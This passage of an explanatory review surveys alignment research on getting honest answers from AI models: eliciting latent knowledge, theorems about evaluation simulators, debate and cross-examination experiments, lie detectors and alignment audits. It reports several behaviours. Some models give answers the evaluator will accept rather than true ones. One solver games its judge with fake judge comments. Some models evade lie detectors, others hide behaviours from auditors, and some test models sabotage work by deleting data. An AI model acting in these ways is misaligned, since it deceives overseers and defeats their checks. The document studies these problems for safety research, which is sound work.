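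Holland and colleagues point to recent work by Bergemann, Koh and Morris on how to reward honesty and obedience when the overseer doesn't know an AI system's preferences or capabilities. Asking for evidence is a simpler way to rely less on knowing the model's aims. The overseer needs to know the size of the model's bias to interpret cheap talk correctly, but in the test report example she only had to know that the model wanted a high score. However, she also had to know that the report existed, and a model that understands the subject better than she does may be the only one that knows what evidence to ask for.

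## Training a model to answer honestly by rewarding its answers

An overseer who trains a model can try to influence its aims. She can ask it questions, reward the right answers, and hope that it still answers correctly when she can't tell which answer is right.

Rewards work well if the overseer eventually learns the truth. Suppose the model thinks a fault is 70% likely. It states a probability p and receives 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if there is a fault and 0 if not. Its average reward is highest, at 0.79, if it states its actual belief of 0.7. The average falls to 0.75 if it states 0.9 and to 0.70 if it states 1. Statisticians call a reward that is highest on average only for reporting one's true belief a strictly proper scoring rule.

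However, a model in use usually receives no reward for its answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the model's honesty then has to carry over from training, even to questions too hard for anyone to mark.

### Two ways to get every training question right

Christiano and colleagues call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the full version of their camera example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and chooses its plans using the model that predicts the camera's pictures. The developers add a reporter, which reads that model's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on plans simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

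Two different reporters would get all of these questions right. A "direct translator" extracts the diamond's location from the predictor's computations and puts it into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief takes the diamond after putting up a screen that shows the camera a perfect image of it, the direct translator will answer that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator will answer that it is still there. Asking more questions won't help an overseer who cannot check the answers, as with the lost maintenance log.

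### Observable facts, latent facts and honesty

Friedl and colleagues make the problem precise with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has a circle for each fact about the world, a square for each decision and a diamond for the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. The arrows into a decision show which facts the decision-maker observes. All other facts are latent for the decision-maker.

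In one example, a model reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its developers ask whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the model can make an informed guess. But the developers have no record of the sunshine, so the reward cannot depend on it directly, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to reward.

The diagram also shows what happens when circumstances change. If the wind gauge jams and always shows zero, the arrow from the real wind to the reading disappears. A model is robustly capable if it gives the answers that earn the most reward after every such change. If such a model's reward depends on the real wind, it will stop relying on the gauge once the gauge jams.

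An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the model considers most likely. A football referee can honestly make a wrong call because his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time, made a mistake, or because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes and ignores their correct reports. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable settings, both kinds of honest mistake disappear once a model is capable enough and its evidence is enough to determine the answer. Its honest answers are then exactly the true ones, so rewarding true answers also rewards honesty. But an evaluator can reward only what she believes to be true.

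### When the model can learn the evaluator's mistakes

In Friedl and colleagues' central example, a model judges whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for a model that predicts the engineer's verdict. The term broadens "human simulator" to include evaluators that aren't people.

| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
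|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Has a subtle bug | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Suppose the training set has 1,000 pieces of code, 20 of them with subtle bugs that the engineer always misses. An honest model earns 980 points and the simulator earns all 1,000. A robustly capable model earns as much as possible, so it must give the engineer's wrong answer on those 20, even though it can detect the bugs. The paper's first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is dishonest and simulates the evaluator.

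"Learnable" is an important condition. If the engineer's attention lapses at random and she mislabels 30% of every kind of code, the true answer still earns a point 70% of the time and the false one only 30%. For yes-or-no questions, mistakes matter only when they fall in a kind of case that the model can recognise and that the evaluator gets wrong more often than right.

The theorem also covers only models that earn the maximum reward. A model that stays honest and earns 98% of the maximum is not robustly capable in this sense, and real training may well produce one. The proof shows that the model gives the engineer's wrong answers in the training cases, not that it simulates her everywhere. Those answers are enough to make the model dishonest, because the definition requires every answer to be honest.

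### When the evaluator is right throughout training

The engineer could remove the 20 misleading examples. If she is then right about everything in training, the honest model and the simulator both score 980 out of 980.

The second theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between all models that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

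The proof compares the goal of saying what is true with the goal of saying what the evaluator will accept. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, so a model that always seeks the evaluator's approval gets a perfect training score. A strategy that is indifferent among models with perfect scores might output this one.

The theorem shows only that an indifferent training strategy may produce a simulator, and it gives no probability that this will happen. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could output either. If ten kinds of subtle bug never appear in training, a perfect training score is compatible with 2^10, or 1,024, patterns of answers about them. Honesty is one pattern and simulation is another, and an indifferent strategy might produce any of them. Evidence that training usually leads to the honest pattern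 would mean that the theorem's assumption did not hold, but it would not contradict the theorem.

The abstract claims more broadly that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model. The proof supports this only for indifferent strategies, and ordinary training favours some models over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies showing that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first, but this does not establish whether honesty is simpler than simulation.

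### Better-equipped evaluators

If an evaluator never made mistakes, a model that simulated her would always tell the truth. Improving the evaluator therefore reduces the harm a simulator can do. It can also help distinguish a simulator from an honest model in training. For example, an engineer could plant a bug that a colleague would miss and mark the code as incorrect. A model that simulates the colleague would then call the code correct and lose a point.

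Christiano and colleagues considered a similar plan for the vault, in which a person tampers with the camera and then labels the result. They found that a reporter can defeat this plan by simulating a very thorough person who checks for every trick people know. This reporter does as well in training as a direct translator, but misses tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

The evaluator could also get help from other AI systems, for instance through debate. Christiano and colleagues don't think such methods are enough, even assuming they work as intended. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain to people why proteins fold that way. If so, the predictor can learn things that even the best-assisted evaluator has not learned.

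These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, without estimating how likely that situation is.

### Making training favour honesty

Developers can also add a penalty meant to fall more heavily on human simulators than on direct translators. Penalising complexity might help, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and ours. But if the predictor is very large and describes the world in unfamiliar terms, that mapping may be more complicated than the model of human reasoning. Penalising computing time has a similar problem, although Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a training set on which it would work.

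A contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main types. One prize-winning idea was to penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose the thief puts up the screen faster in each successive scenario, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The world barely changes between the last two scenarios, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes the stored text only slightly but describes a very different world, so an honest reporter's answers would also jump.

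Harris and colleagues tried telling the model how good its evaluator is. They trained a small language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right, and rewarded it to varying degrees for agreeing with wrong answers. A label in each prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility, from 50% to 150%. Rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than accepting it when the label was below 100%, and less when it was above. They then tested the model with a label of 0%, which it had not seen in training. On average it accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect.

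In effect, this method requires the model to simulate an ideal evaluator, which would mean answering honestly. But the ideal evaluator lies outside the training data, so the concern raised by the second theorem still applies. The model has to extend the pattern in that data correctly, and in these runs it did so about two-thirds of the time, on a task where researchers could check every answer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system without rewarding it for answers that please an evaluator. The system would learn from text that distinguishes "someone claimed that the code is correct" from "the code is correct". It would have to treat the truth of each claim as a possible explanation of why people made it. The overseer could then ask about the code and get an answer about the code itself, rather than a forecast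 of what people would say.

Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to an earlier version of this design. How much those results threaten the design again depends on indifference. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour the intended reading, because one fact can explain statements from many sources, but they present this as an assumption that needs testing. They also acknowledge that their design does not fully solve the problem, since the system might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

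### Finding what the model represents as true

The theorems concern rewards that depend on what the developers observe. If developers could read a model's beliefs from its internal state, they could reward it for reporting them.

Elicitation methods that use no human labels try to find such beliefs indirectly. One method looks for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that this method reached 80% accuracy on a task where people managed about 60%, which matched training on the correct labels. The method failed when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun without telling the model, because nothing would lead the model to that definition.

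A method meant to find the truth may also find something else that is easier to detect. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The tests included "probes", which look for a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. A probe that finds what a person believes instead of what is true has found the basis of an evaluation simulator. These experiments used fairly small models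 and did not cover methods that retrain the whole model.

Training a model against an internal lie detector also risks teaching it to evade the detector instead of answering honestly. The detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) caught 99.8% of lies when it was allowed false alarms on 25% of honest answers, but only 35% when it was allowed none. Unusual wording could fool it, so a model can earn the reward by rewording its lies.

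### Signs that a model knows more than it says

Some models already say what their developers will accept instead of what they know. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Cywiński, 2026) studied Chinese models that often make false statements about topics such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly. Three methods most reliably brought out the truth: leaving out the formatting that marks a conversation, showing the model examples of other questions and answers, and training it to be honest on unrelated subjects. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models. The researchers could tell which methods worked because they knew the facts. An overseer asking about something she can't check would have to choose a method without being able to test its answers this way.

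A model's actions can also reveal that its answers are dishonest. Suppose a model says that each of 100 machines has a 50% chance of being faulty. Half of them are faulty, and the model sends repair crews to 45 of those and only 5 of the sound ones. Its choices contain information about the faults that its statements leave out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) bases a test on this idea. If a rational model states its probabilities honestly, someone who knows those probabilities should learn nothing more about the truth from its actions. A model can pass the test without being honest, for example by acting on the same false answers it gives.

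For current models, the gap between stated and inferred beliefs may often be small. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many of their responses and used them to predict other responses. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of responses. This is good evidence that such models are consistent, but a consistent evaluation simulator would also do well on this test.

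### When the model's concepts do not match

Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same set of facts. Without this assumption, it may be unclear what an honest answer is.

In the simplest mismatch, the predictor in the vault example records what is at each point in space but has no separate entry for "the diamond". A translator can search the points for a diamond and report where it is. But a model might predict the course of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants. If the overseer asks whether the mayor supports a policy, nothing in that model directly corresponds to the question, even though the model might accurately predict what the mayor will say.

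Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to cases where the answer is clear. If someone has swapped the diamond for glass and the model has correctly predicted the consequences, "the diamond is still there" is wrong on any reasonable translation. If a thief has cut off a third of the diamond, honest translators might disagree about whether it is still there. An overseer can avoid many disasters with reliable answers to the clear cases alone.

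Even those answers may be hard to get. One proposal searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best, then has them label the training data using the improved picture. But that picture may not include the concepts of a diamond or a robber, and people would then have to work out what in it corresponds to them. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether matching concepts in this way makes up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

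### Agreement when one party is unaware of a possibility

A mismatch in concepts also affects the theorems about agreement. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the camera, the model assigns a 90% probability to the diamond being safe, 5% to it being visibly gone, and 5% to it being gone with a screen hiding the theft. The overseer has never thought of screens, but she gives the other two possibilities the same odds as the model does, 90 to 5.

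The camera then shows the diamond. The overseer is now certain that the diamond is safe, while the model's probability is 90/95, or about 95%. She doesn't know they disagree, because in every state she can imagine, anyone who had seen the picture would be certain too. Their disagreement is therefore not common knowledge, so Aumann's theorem does not rule it out. The economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper have extended the theorem to parties who are aware of different possibilities, provided their priors match on the possibilities they share, but this does not improve the less aware party's estimate.

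Exchanging estimates may not help her either. If the model's estimate is 95%, she has received a message to which she had assigned zero probability, and Bayes' rule does not define how she should update on it. She may decide that the model has made a small error and remain certain.

The model can do better by saying that there might be a screen in front of the camera. This adds a state to her list, which she could not do by updating on the old list. Bayes' rule does not give a probability for the new state, but she can keep her old odds, use the model's 5% for the screen, and calculate the 95% herself. She can also send someone to look. If the tampering instead relied on an effect in the camera's transistors that she could not yet understand, she would have to learn some physics first or trust the model.

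## What experiments with people and language models show

To measure how well a dialogue works, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the overseer doesn't. They usually hide a text from the overseer or choose an overseer that is worse at the task than the model. These experiments can show what happens when a model has more evidence or more skill than its overseer. They show much less about models that use concepts the overseer lacks. They also show much less about models with aims of their own, because outside the auditing studies, researchers either told the model what to argue or let it give its best answer.

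### Debates with and without hidden evidence

In experiments before 2025, debate worked best when the judge could not see the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about texts that only the debaters could read. The debates helped weaker judges, especially when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters. A single persuasive consultant made judges less accurate, because they agreed more often with stronger consultants, whether or not the consultants were right. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge could read everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently improve on the judge answering alone.

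This pattern fits the theorems about debate, because a quotation from a text the overseer can't see is close to the ideal final claim for her to judge. If she has already read the whole text, a debate gives her no new evidence and helps only by showing her where to look.

Random consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, since a judge who always believes the consultant will be correct only half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a harder baseline and hid no information from the judge. A model solved a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle and argued for its own solution. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows the improvement in the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising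 correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
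| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points. For the last two pairs, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. In both, the critic was no better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and once the critic had spoken, the judge did less checking of its own and instead summarised the critic's objection. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

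The theorems about debate assume that neither problem occurs. Where neither did, the judge scored within three points of the critic. Most of the improvement came from recognising wrong solutions.

Verdicts based on the critic's first statement matched those based on the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In the theorems, debaters use many rounds to narrow a disagreement until the judge can settle it, but a critic who can name an input on which a program fails can do this in one statement.

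### Widening the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in skill between the overseer and the stronger model grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one model was the overseer and the other tried to defeat it. They measured the models' general skill by their Elo ratings on a chatbot leaderboard. The Elo scale comes from chess, and a player with a 400-point lead should win ten games for every one it loses.

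They then fitted lines showing how performance in each game rises with general skill, and used them to model a chain of oversight in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain works only if every step succeeds. The table shows the calculated chance of bridging a 400-point gap using the best number of steps.

| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
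|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing between two answers would win half of all single debates by guessing. More encouragingly, on three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. In the hidden-fault game, general skill helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a fault that worked.

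If two strong debaters cancel each other out, as debate's designers hoped, the judge's success should not depend on the debaters' strength. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the questions were equally hard throughout, so more capable judges may have known more of the answers. In that case, the result is weak evidence of how well they evaluated the arguments.

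### Cross-examining a single model

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested a dialogue modelled on interactive proofs. A prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims that the verifier can check separately. The verifier can accept the argument, reject it, or challenge the claim it finds most suspicious, and the dialogue lasts up to 12 turns. The researchers treated an answer as reliable if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

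In a test on 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. The verifier accepted 77% of the answers. Of these, 84% were right, compared with 52% of the rest. When the verifier had to make at least one challenge before accepting an answer, it accepted 65%, and 90% of those were right.

A method with no dialogue did slightly better. The researchers asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept only unanimous answers, which covered 72% of questions and were right 91.5% of the time. This took eight model calls per question, compared with about three for the basic dialogue and six for the stricter one. Repeated questioning and dialogue each caught some errors the other missed, and answers that passed both were right 96% of the time.

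On the much harder *Humanity's Last Exam*, the same pair of models produced the opposite result, and answers that passed were less likely to be right than the others (15% against 22%). Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, answers that passed were again more likely to be right (59% against 31%).

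Haiku lacked the protections of a verifier in an interactive proof. It challenged whatever looked suspicious instead of choosing challenges at random, and it could check the replies only against its own knowledge. The results fit the framework for verifiers that make mistakes, in which weaker checks give less protection. They don't test soundness against a dishonest prover, because every prover defended its own best answer.

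### Training against a weaker judge

A judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly once a model has been trained to score well with it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style maths problems. All its rewards came from a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

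When the model trained alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic, whose gains equaled the solver's losses. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy reached 77.3% with training on the correct answers.

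The two-point gain is small, but the stability is valuable because without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop solo training. The solo run closely resembles what Friedl and colleagues' theorem predicts when a model can learn an evaluator's mistakes, and the critic made those mistakes harder to exploit.

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie held up less well with a weaker judge. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then mainly bluffed, making up quotations or falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver was allowed to reply, accuracy rose nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge, so extra rounds can help when the judge is easily misled.

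In another test, the researchers trained the critic directly on the correct answers, and it learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. But when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. So a model can have the information an overseer needs, and be rewarded for conveying it, and still have difficulty doing so.

### How people revise their beliefs

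The theorems about exchanging estimates assume that both parties update correctly. Carro and colleagues studied how well people revise their beliefs on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew much about. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant.

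Part of the improvement may be a return towards chance, since the debate group started below 50% on questions with two options. A separate group who read debates started at 52% and reached 63%, but the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve their accuracy. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, produced the best result, 65.3%.

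When language models were the judges, the results varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (a change that could be due to chance), and the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate corrects people but not weaker AI models. However, all five commercial models chose the right statement at least 84% of the time before the debate, so the experiment compares people with models that had much less to learn.

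In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. Debaters won more often when defending the view they had consistently given beforehand, which supports the idea that arguing against one's own belief is harder. But when another model compared their arguments directly, it rated the ones against their own views as better. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second.

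Recchia and colleagues studied how people respond to a model they know is usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They then chatted with a GPT-3.5 model whose initial answer was right for three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's initial answer. Some first read arguments for both sides, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no significant benefit overall.

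In the second study, 106 people each worked on 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. They scored 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers averaged 73%.

After their research, the people who had seen GPT-4's answers were more confident in them, including the wrong ones. On questions where the model is wrong, good evidence should on average lower a Bayesian's confidence in its answer, however confident she was at the start. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, a tendency to look for and favour support for what one already believes. People who found that one of GPT-4's supporting claims was true may have become more confident in its conclusion.

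They also reanalyzed the data from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had scored higher with the assistant than either they or the assistant did alone. On the factual questions, participants who sent the assistant more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that some participants succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and accepting the assistant's answer when they didn't, although harder questions may instead have led to longer chats. That strategy doesn't require people to tell a good argument from a bad one. It works when they know things the model doesn't, so its advantage shrinks as models learn more.

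### Auditing a model by talking to it

In an alignment audit, an investigator looks for behaviour that a model conceals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for practising such audits. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess it. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any described the behaviour.

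With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. Three tools raised this to more than 50%. All three still worked by sending text and reading the reply, but they didn't follow the normal form of a conversation. A helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for them.

| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues a plain document, with no chat format | 58.0% |
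| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The model continues a reply whose first words the tool supplies | 51.6% |

When the investigator had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation alone.

The tools probably work in part by bringing out traces of the training data. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts. Similarly, having the model continue plain documents worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. No investigator could read the training data directly, so the study doesn't measure how much that would help.

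Access to the models' internal activity was of limited help. Tools that used it raised average success from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with the more effective training against confessing. One tool, meant to push a model's activity towards honesty, made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator succeeded only 22% of the time with it.

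Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, and another in which auditors who had access only to models' inputs and outputs could not identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

These results are consistent with the lost maintenance log argument that no questioning can expose a model that always answers as an honest one would. Most of the models in *AuditBench* fall well short of that. Some flatter the user or promote themselves in ordinary replies, and conversation revealed those behaviours reliably. Behaviour that appears only in particular situations was harder to find. One model is sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws, and conversation exposed it in one of 16 attempts.

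The investigator sometimes failed to think of the right explanation even when it had good evidence. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected test results. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to features connected with the format of programming problems, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. It never formed the right hypothesis, which it could have tested.

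An overseer can also miss a problem that appears only in some settings. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage work, for example by deleting data, and used them in a blind audit. The models generally do this only when the company uses them internally, so an investigator whose questions don't resemble that use may see nothing wrong.
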